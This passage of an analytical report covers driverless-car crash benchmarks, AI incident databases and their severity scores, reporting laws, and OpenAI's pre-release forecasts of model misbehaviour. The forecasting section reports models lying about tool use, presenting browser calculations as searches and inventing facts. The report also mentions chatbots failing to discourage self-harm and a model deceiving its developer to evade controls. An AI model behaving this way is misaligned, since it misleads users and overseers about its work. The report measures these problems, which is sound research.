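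The correction for underreporting is larger and less certain for crashes that only damage property. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60 per cent in one place and 69.7 per cent in another, which would multiply the recorded human rate by 2.5 or 3.3. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) estimated 77 per cent for passenger vehicles in rear-end collisions, a multiplier of 4.3. These crashes are the most numerous, but comparisons based on them aren't the most trustworthy because the result would depend largely on which figure the assessor chose.

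Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by removing minor crashes from the driverless side. They read company reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 per cent. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the reports and found them in 16 per cent of the "no" cases, 42 per cent of the "maybe" cases and 68 per cent of the "yes" cases. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company, instead based its human benchmark on 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving, in a study that didn't depend on drivers to report their own crashes.

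The choice of human drivers can matter more than underreporting. Removing Waymo's correction makes its human injury rates directly comparable with the institute's:

| City | Waymo's human rate, per million miles | Without the 32 per cent correction | Institute's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

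The two sources agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ more than threefold in San Francisco. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. San Francisco accounts for over half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes. Using the institute's rate there, with the correction for underreporting, would lower Waymo's overall reduction from 82 to 71 per cent. Also dropping the correction everywhere would lower it to 57 per cent. The 57 per cent figure is probably too pessimistic, since Waymo's weighting matches its routes better, but it indicates the uncertainty more fairly than the narrow interval in the table of results.

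Injuries are also less likely in driverless crashes because a taxi between fares has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes compared, against 66 per cent of the human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44 per cent. Jang attributes about 42 per cent of the gap to empty vehicles. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries. This is a good reason to think empty seats explain only a small part of the overall result.

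### The federal reporting order

Most of these studies use crash reports that companies must file under the Standing General Order, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2021. The order covers crashes that happen while a vehicle's automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. At first it covered almost any physical contact. Waymo estimates that 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed each party's speed by less than one mile an hour.

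An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 added minimum levels of property damage for reporting, which are closer to the thresholds for police reports. The number of reports could therefore fall sharply without any change in how the cars drive. Crashes that cause an injury or set off an airbag must still be reported, so trends in those crashes are safer to compare before and after the amendment.

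The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) had to divide incidents from several places by California's miles alone. The reports also need a lot of cleaning. Jang reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 separate incidents. For the driver of an empty car, Waymo enters "none" while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 incidents from Waymo and one from all other companies combined.

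Some written crash accounts omit facts that determine severity. Jang had a language model judge from these accounts whether each crash was serious enough to involve the police. It missed 18 per cent of the crashes in which an airbag deployed because the accounts didn't mention the airbag, although the company had recorded it elsewhere on the form.

The best-known reporting failure involved Cruise. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the agency reached a consent order with the company over its failure to report the crash fully.

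The crash was in the federal record, so a simple count would have included it, but the first reports left out the part that the taxi's own software had caused and that made the injuries worse. An analyst reading them could have blamed the other driver and seen little to fix. A legal duty to report makes an event more likely to enter the record, but the company still writes the account and has the most to lose when the event is severe. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report, but without mileage they couldn't tell whether Cruise's crash rate had been unusually high.

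### Extrapolating from near-crashes

Near-crashes are far more common than crashes, so researchers have tried to use them to estimate crash rates. One measure of near-crashes is time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. It reaches zero in a crash. Another is how quickly the car slows during hard braking.

Analysts can extrapolate from near-crashes to crashes using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations. They pick a threshold, such as one second, and record how far each dangerous event falls below it. Under fairly general conditions, these shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a dangerous event falls at least y seconds below the threshold is then (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the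 tail. With a one-second threshold, setting y to one second gives the chance that a near-crash becomes a crash.

Suppose a fleet has 100 events below one second in a million miles, and σ is 0.2 seconds (both numbers are invented). With so few events, the analyst can estimate ξ only to within about 0.2 either way:

| Shape of the tail (ξ) | Predicted crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
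| −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 |

The same near-crashes are therefore consistent with a fleet that never crashes and with one that crashes three times every million miles. In practice, estimates of σ and ξ tend to offset each other, which narrows the range somewhat. More events would narrow it further.

Tests against real crashes have had mixed results. In *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) estimated crashes at junctions with traffic lights from the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. Their estimates had a promising relationship with the crash records but wide margins of error. In *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation and Implications for Autonomous Vehicles*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) found that the estimated collision rate depended heavily on the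 measure of danger they chose.

The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near-crashes. A car that detects a pedestrian late will brake hard and leave a near-crash in the log, but one that never detects the pedestrian won't brake. Reducing late detections would therefore improve the near-crash record without reducing missed detections. Even with an accurate crash estimate, estimating deaths would require another model.

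### From injuries to deaths

Waymo's results for less severe crashes are still a good reason to expect fewer deaths. Its advantage doesn't shrink as crashes get worse, and many fatal crashes are more violent versions of collisions that it largely avoids. At junctions, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. Its cars also don't drive drunk, and they are designed to obey speed limits. Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and found that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but it doesn't cover crashes that only a computer would cause, because the simulated crashes all came from human driving.

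The advantage also varies by type of crash. Rear-end crashes that caused injury were only 48 per cent below the human level, mostly because other drivers still hit Waymo's cars. The results cover city streets but not motorways. The cars travel only on roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Deaths on faster roads could have a different mix of causes, so the extrapolation is reasonable only for the kind of driving the fleet has already done.

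It also assumes that the cars stay the same. The software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), calls this condition "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's record combines many software releases. An older example on its page gives 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The 200 million miles since then had about 46, or 0.23 per million. New cities may explain part of the fall, but the overall average probably understates the safety of recent versions. A bad update could still make the next version less safe than that average.

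Cars that share software can all acquire the same fault overnight, unlike human drivers. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, so the second collision wasn't independent of the first. The damage was minor, and Waymo later recalled the software.

Suppose a driverless fleet travels 200 million miles a year and its usual death rate is 80 per cent below that of human drivers, which means about 0.4 deaths a year instead of 2.2. It also gets 20 software updates a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of introducing a hidden fault that kills 100 people before anyone can stop the cars. Those faults add an average of 2 deaths a year, bringing the total to about 2.4, so the fleet is slightly more dangerous than human drivers. But it has a 90 per cent chance of going five years without such a fault, and it would look 80 per cent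 safer than human drivers during that time.

For this danger, exposure is measured in updates, not miles. By the rule of three, 100 updates without a disaster rule out only a chance above about 3 per cent per update, which is 30 times the chance in the example. Driving a billion more miles on the same software wouldn't lower that limit.

Releasing updates gradually would help much more. If a faulty update reached only a twentieth of the cars before engineers noticed, it might kill five people instead of 100, and the fleet would again be much safer than human drivers. But a gradual release offers little protection against a fault that goes unnoticed until every car has it, or against an attacker who takes control of the whole fleet at once.

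## AI incident databases and their severity scores

Driverless taxis have compulsory crash reports and published mileage, but few other AI systems have both. For chatbots, facial recognition and most other systems, the public record of harm is a handful of databases built mainly from news stories. Anyone who wants to check a risk tier against real events has to start with these databases, so the check depends on how events get into them and how their severity is scored.

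### From news story to incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on contributors to submit articles. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named people. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some also set up keyword alerts. An editor then decides whether each article describes a new incident.

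*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a story to describe a specific event in which somebody or something was harmed or nearly harmed, and the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors add a second article or a later lawsuit about the same event to the existing record. They record public allegations without trying to establish whether each one is true.

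The database's definition of a near miss is narrow. If a fraudster clones a relative's voice and a bank employee stops the transfer at the last moment, the event counts as a near miss. If a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. The database therefore leaves out many of the partial failures that reactor analysts would treat as precursors.

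The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated system, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Language models sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID.

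Much of that gap may come from the OECD monitor's method, which groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit reported months after an accident can appear as a second incident. The monitor also picks up articles about general trends. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, has a broader definition of an incident and, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), includes events that only "potentially" cause harm.

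Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and pass the record on, and then the people running the database must pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. The probabilities of passing each filter multiply, so 53 per cent of cases reach the database if the chance at each filter is 90 per cent, but fewer than 5 per cent do if it is 60 per cent.

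AI incident databases are probably much more likely to record a chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. A database could therefore show over ten times as many incidents of the first type even if both were equally common.

Companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them to the securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of those 1,901 incidents.

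### How incidents get their severity scores

Classifying incidents by hand is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reported that only 214 incidents had been classified under the detailed harm scheme on which MIT later based its severity scale. MIT's tracker uses a language model instead. In the original design, as Mylius describes it, the model first summarises the reports and lists the harms, then rates the severity of each harm in a second request. That request contains only the structured list, because commentary in the original articles had led to misclassifications.

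In spot-checks, Mylius found that the tool's rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about 20 per cent of incidents, and two levels on a five-level scale can separate a minor incident from a severe one.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more formal test. Two experts independently rated the severity of 10 types of harm in each of 10 incidents, giving 100 pairs of ratings. MIT measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-level gap counts nine times as much as a one-level gap. The experts' kappa for severity was only 0.31.

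Other judgements about incidents are much more consistent:

| Judgement | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm (MIT) | Two experts | 0.31 (weighted) |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act (MIT) | Two experts | 0.56 (weighted) |
| Whether an incident involves a given harm from chatbots (Mengesha and colleagues) | Humans with each other | 0.68 |
| The same | Language model with humans | 0.81 |
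| Type of risk, who was harmed and which company was involved (Allmendinger and colleagues) | Language model with one human | 0.92 |

The samples are small and the kappas aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern is plausible because raters can agree more easily that a chatbot gave dangerous advice than on how bad the result was.

The kappa of 0.31 may understate how consistent the experts were. A few disagreements can lower kappa sharply when nearly all ratings are the same. Most of the 100 ratings were probably "Negligible", because MIT gives an incident that rating for every type of harm that the reports don't mention. In an older version of the tracker, MIT found only one incident with direct environmental damage above that level.

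MIT also compared eight language models with the labels that the two experts agreed on after discussion. Several models matched or exceeded 0.31 for severity, but this standard is easy to meet because a consensus label removes some individual mistakes. A third expert would probably also agree with it more often than the first two agreed with each other. Haiku 4.5, one of the best models on severity, was the least consistent overall. It repeated its own answers 69 per cent of the time across all five classifications, compared with 94 per cent for Opus 4.6.

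The models did worst on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. MIT studied the errors and rewrote the instructions, after which Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classifications. But MIT tested it on the same 10 incidents that had guided the rewriting, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones. MIT plans to set aside a separate group of incidents for later checks.

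Some inconsistency comes from the reports, which may omit how many people were hurt or how much money they lost. Ratings also vary more for harms such as lost civil rights, which have no natural unit, than for deaths or dollars. An incident can also have more than one score. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export of the tracker's data with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. An analyst who used the direct score could rank incidents differently from one who used the highest of the three.

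A database field can also measure something other than what the analyst needs. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used a rating of overall national-security impact as a stand-in for the severity of 75 incidents involving automated cars. None was rated "severe", although they included two well-known deaths, involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018. The three highest-rated incidents included allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its software.

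Classification errors distort the top severity tiers most because so few incidents belong there. Suppose 15 of 1,500 incidents are severe and a classifier finds 12 of them. If it also wrongly rates 2 per cent of the other 1,485 as severe, it adds about 30 false cases, so roughly 70 per cent of the incidents it rates as severe are mistakes. People could correct most of these errors by rereading the 42 incidents in that tier, but they would miss the three severe ones that the classifier rated too low.

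### The database against California's collision reports

Driverless cars are one of the few cases where a news-based record can be tested against a compulsory one. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares 793 of these reports with the AIID's car incidents, month by month, from January 2019 to February 2025.

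The AIID had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state received as many as 22 reports. The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because news coverage often lags behind events, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

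They then used a fixed rule to put each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", based on how high the count was for that record and whether it was rising. The two records were in the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

This result was partly inevitable because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months counted. The rule puts every such month in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence", but California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 months could not match. Kappa therefore could not have exceeded 0.40, even if the records had matched in every other month. In the remaining 39 months, the records matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance, so agreement was still weak but a little better than the headline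 figure suggests.

The counts are also very small. With so few months, a correlation of 0.123 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.11 to 0.34, so a modest relationship remains possible. The paper reports 85 months of data, but January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months. It also gives California's monthly range as 0 to 22 while stating that no month had zero. Neither error is likely to hide strong agreement, but the exact figures shouldn't be relied on until someone resolves them.

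The larger difficulty is that the two records cover different things. The AIID includes crashes in other states, near misses and Teslas with a human supervising, while California's reports include minor bumps that no journalist would cover. Their monthly counts might therefore not rise and fall together even if both records were complete. The test is good evidence that AIID counts can't substitute for collision counts, but it can't show what share of serious crashes the AIID misses.

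The Cruise case is more persuasive than the correlation. When Cruise suspended its driverless taxis in October 2023, its collisions in the state's record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The news-based AIID series rose over the same period because the suspension attracted so much coverage. An analyst using only AIID could have concluded that the danger had increased when the cars were no longer operating.

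The researchers also divided AIID incidents by the miles driven in California and found a falling rate. They took this as a sign that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than more dangerous driving. But the trend is not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, chance would produce a slope at least that steep about 27 per cent of the time. The calculation uses only 39 incidents over four years, which is too few to tell a falling rate from a steady one.

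As a remedy, the researchers propose having a panel of experts read the incident reports and apply their knowledge of the industry. To illustrate this, the researchers identified the main changes themselves, including Cruise's arrival and departure. This is a reasonable way to use the database, but they already knew the history and had seen the state's data. A fair test would use experts who didn't know the history and hadn't seen the data.

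Deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people) have no compulsory record to compare with. The same paper analyses 296 deepfake incidents and uses the popularity of eight open-source tools on the software site GitHub as a measure of exposure. It finds a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, but a version that divides the data more finely puts the main jump in January 2023.

The choice of denominator matters even more. The last eight months had the most incidents, 13.2 a month, but the adjusted risk was back near its long-run average because the tools had become so popular on GitHub. That popularity is a poor measure of how many deepfakes people make, so it is impossible to say whether the risk per deepfake had fallen.

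### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a stricter procedure. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm, and the period covered. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and grades the evidence. Direct measurement gets the highest grade, followed by a combination of indirect sources, and then a range supplied by experts. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains.

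The label depends on how the two trends compare. "Escalating" means that harm per exposure is rising while exposure is steady or rising. "Mitigating" means that harm per exposure is falling while exposure is rising, so total harm can still grow.

Their main example is estimating how many conversations between American users and chatbots about suicide or self-harm include a reply that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. They first used a language model to search the AIID for a minimum count. The model found two matching incidents in 2024, with one conversation each. For 2025, it found 12 incidents and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

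Almost all of that increase, which was at least about 5,000-fold, came from two of the 12 entries. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote various harms. Neither described one specific event. The other ten entries included six individual cases and three safety tests in which researchers had provoked bad replies.

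The team caught this by reading the entries. The abstention rule wouldn't have flagged it even if it had applied to the count, because 110,025 is only 11 times 10,014. In the OECD monitor, the team found 77 matches for 2025, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

The team based its main estimate on OpenAI's own figures. The company reported that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also graded its models' replies in difficult conversations of this kind. From this, the team estimated that about 60 per cent of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. The team applied these figures to all chatbots used in the United States.

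| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesirable reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% |

The label is "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating". These weights depend on the team's rough guesses about how wrong each estimate could be.

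The calculation is useful, but it contains less evidence than its many inputs suggest. It multiplies exposure by the share of undesirable replies to estimate harm, so the user numbers mostly cancel out when harm is divided by exposure. This leaves OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which the calculation also applies to its competitors. If the share of undesirable replies had stayed at 60 per cent throughout 2025, the calculation would have given about 7 million harmful conversations and shown no improvement.

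The other examples show the value of abstaining. The team found the evidence too weak to classify AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, or deepfake investment scams. Only driverless cars received a confident label, again "mitigating", because reported crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025.

That comparison assumes that reporting biases stay the same between periods and so cancel out, but the federal rules for reporting driverless crashes became less demanding in June 2025. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because companies no longer had to report certain crashes.

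### Estimating what the databases miss

Capture-recapture is a statistical method for estimating how many members of a population have not been counted. Ecologists developed it for animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases a disease registry has missed, as in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022).

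Suppose one database lists 60 harmful chatbot incidents in a year, another lists 100, and 30 are on both lists (invented numbers). The first database includes 30 of the second's 100 incidents, so it appears to include 30 per cent of all incidents. If so, the total is 60 divided by 0.3, or 200. Together the databases list 130 different incidents, so an estimated 70 are on neither list.

This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. News-based databases badly violate that assumption. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, but journalists covered only 200. If the first database caught 30 per cent of those 200 and the second caught half, independently of each other, they would again have 60 and 100 incidents with 30 in common. The estimate would still be 200, which leaves out the 800 that no journalist covered.

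Poor matching instead inflates the estimate. If editors describe the same event differently and the analyst recognises only 20 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. A third list would let the analyst model some of the dependence between pairs of lists, but the estimate would still miss incidents that have no chance of appearing on any list.

A better second list would come from a different source, such as insurance claims, court files or company logs. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) suggests a similar use for aviation accidents that several authorities record independently. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, though so far only with synthetic data.

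Audits are more reliable, and drug safety researchers have carried out many. Drug regulators have long relied on doctors to report suspected side effects. To find out how many go unreported, researchers search patients' records or monitor whole wards, then check which of the reactions they find were reported to the regulator. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of underreporting. In the median study, 94 per cent of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

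If 94 per cent of adverse reactions to a drug go unreported, the true number is about 17 times the recorded one. At 82 per cent it is about six times, and at 98 per cent it is 50 times. A regulator who corrected one drug's count using the typical rate for other drugs could therefore be wrong several-fold.

Mengesha and colleagues cite a comparable figure for fraud. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. From this, they suggest that victims of one kind of cryptocurrency scam may outnumber recorded complaints by about 20 to one. That ratio is probably too high for this scam, because people who have lost their savings have more reason to complain than someone who bought a useless diet pill.

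An AI audit would need to be large to estimate underreporting precisely. Suppose inspectors examine a random sample of deployments and find 40 harmful failures, two of which were already in a database. The estimated reporting probability is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.6 to 17 per cent, so the true number of failures could be six to about 160 times the recorded number. If they found 400 failures, 20 of them already recorded, the range would narrow to about 13 to 32 times.

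California already has the records needed for one such audit. Someone could check whether each reported collision that injured a person appears in the AIID. The share that appears would estimate the probability that the database includes a reported injury crash, which can't be estimated from a correlation between monthly counts.

### What companies must report

New laws could eventually supply better records, though most of what companies file will stay out of public view.

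| Law | What companies must report | In force | Near misses | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Originally due in August 2026; EU lawmakers moved to delay the main high-risk rules | No | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Since August 2025 | No | No duty to publish |
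| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and loss of control of frontier models | Since January 2026 | A few | Only anonymised summaries, from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar events involving frontier models | From January 2027 | A few | No duty to publish reports |

The EU counts an incident as serious only if it has led to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, while reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine the two sets. A proposed delay would move the main high-risk rules to December 2027 or later, so a substantial record of incident reports under Article 73 is unlikely before then.

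California's SB 53 covers a handful of companies that train the most powerful models. They normally have 15 days to report a listed incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York will give companies 72 hours to report.

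*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) adds China and South Korea to the list of places with reporting duties for general-purpose AI. China's rules require companies to report illegal content, which is very different from reporting accidents.

Wei and Heim also studied reporting in nine industries and found that the same system can rarely be used both to punish companies and to learn from mistakes, because the threat of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. In American aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for this reason, since it doesn't regulate airlines. Under the AI laws, reports go to governments that can penalise the same companies. These laws may bring in reports of serious harms that would be hard to hide, but they are poorly suited to collecting near misses.

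American securities law is more public, but its purpose is different, as it requires listed companies to disclose risks that matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Half of the incidents they matched involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either before or after the event.

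### Whether any tier could be calibrated

These records contain few or no catastrophes, so they cannot be used to calibrate a tier for catastrophic harm. The middle tiers are more promising in principle, but calibrating them requires data on exposure and on the probability that an incident is reported, and the AIID and the OECD monitor provide neither.

A reporting probability borrowed from another field would be too imprecise. The middle half of the drug studies implies multipliers from about six to 50, a ninefold range. If each risk tier covers a tenfold range of probability, that uncertainty alone could move a system into the next tier.

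Rankings need less information, but it would still be unwise to conclude from the AIID that chatbots are more dangerous than credit-scoring models, because journalists notice chatbots far more. Comparing two chatbots that attract similar press attention in the same country is more reasonable, provided we know how many people use each. Severity scores could help with such comparisons if at least two people checked every incident near the top of the scale.

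The EU's high-risk category probably offers the best chance of calibrating risk scores. The AI Act requires many high-risk systems to be registered in an EU database, which would give regulators a rough count of systems to compare with serious-incident reports. They would still need to know how heavily each system is used, and to audit a random sample for unreported incidents. With that information, they could test whether a category such as hiring software has more serious incidents per use than another, and whether a provider's stated risk was roughly right. Outsiders could repeat the test only if regulators published the figures.

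## Forecasting model misbehaviour before release and checking it afterwards

Incident databases rarely record how much an AI system was used, and they miss most incidents. A company that runs a chatbot can avoid both problems when it studies its own model's replies, because it can count them and search a random sample for bad ones. If the company forecasts how often a new model will give bad replies, it can check the forecast within weeks of release. But this check measures bad replies, such as invented facts or hateful text, rather than harm, and most bad replies hurt nobody.

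In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation for forecasting a model's misbehaviour before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and tested it on several of the company's own models.

### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
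2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers settle on a grader, which is a language model with written instructions for recognising it. The share of simulated replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast, and the researchers then freeze both.
5. After release, the same graders check a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

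If a grader flags 30 of 100,000 simulated replies and later flags 45 of 100,000 real ones, the forecast was 1.5 times too low.

OpenAI's usual tests can't forecast misbehaviour this directly. One set, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real messages that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.1 failed on 15.9 per cent of the challenging prompts about hate, but only 0.038 per cent of its ordinary replies were hateful. To predict the second figure from the first, an analyst has to assume that the relationship between them in earlier models still holds.

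### The GPT-5.4 test

Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were types of forbidden content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool. The researchers measured the real rates between 7 and 21 days after release. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all.

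The best-known result is how often the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common with the new model. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was right in 12 (92 per cent), compared with 7 (54 per cent) for Challenging Prompts. The cases were pooled across three releases and nine types of forbidden content.

Three of the 13 cases involve extremist content, for which every model had a perfect score on Challenging Prompts. That test therefore predicted no change and was marked wrong each time. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. The simulation still looks better, but the gap is smaller and the sample is tiny. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the simulation was right 8 times out of 14 and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

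A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it is more useful to measure how often the simulation is right when it forecasts a large change. By the paper's published rates, it forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. That is a good record for a warning system, if it holds up in a larger sample.

The forecast rates were also close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

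This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and almost any sensible forecast would rank those two correctly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2.

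### No clear gain over assuming no change

Williams and colleagues had registered a test of the simulation against this no-change forecast. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

| Behaviour (flagged replies per 100,000) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
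| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation had some large successes and failures that the average doesn't show. It correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which the no-change forecast missed. But it also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. The score gives the most weight to common behaviours such as this one, so leaving it out would put the simulation ahead. Testing 20 behaviours in one release wasn't enough to show an advantage, but the simulation could still be useful.

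The largest relative error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low and was wrong about the direction of change. A developer who relied on it would have thought the problem was almost solved.

Williams and colleagues registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on 20 April. They first looked at the real results the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to those results. They then found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods.

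| Version | p-value against no change | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not significantly beat either rival. A single wrong figure can distort such comparisons. Before it was corrected, the registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 was 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, and this error made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. Because the corrections came after they had seen the results, Williams and colleagues say that the last p-value in the table shouldn't count as confirmation, even though it is below 0.05.

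### Where the errors came from

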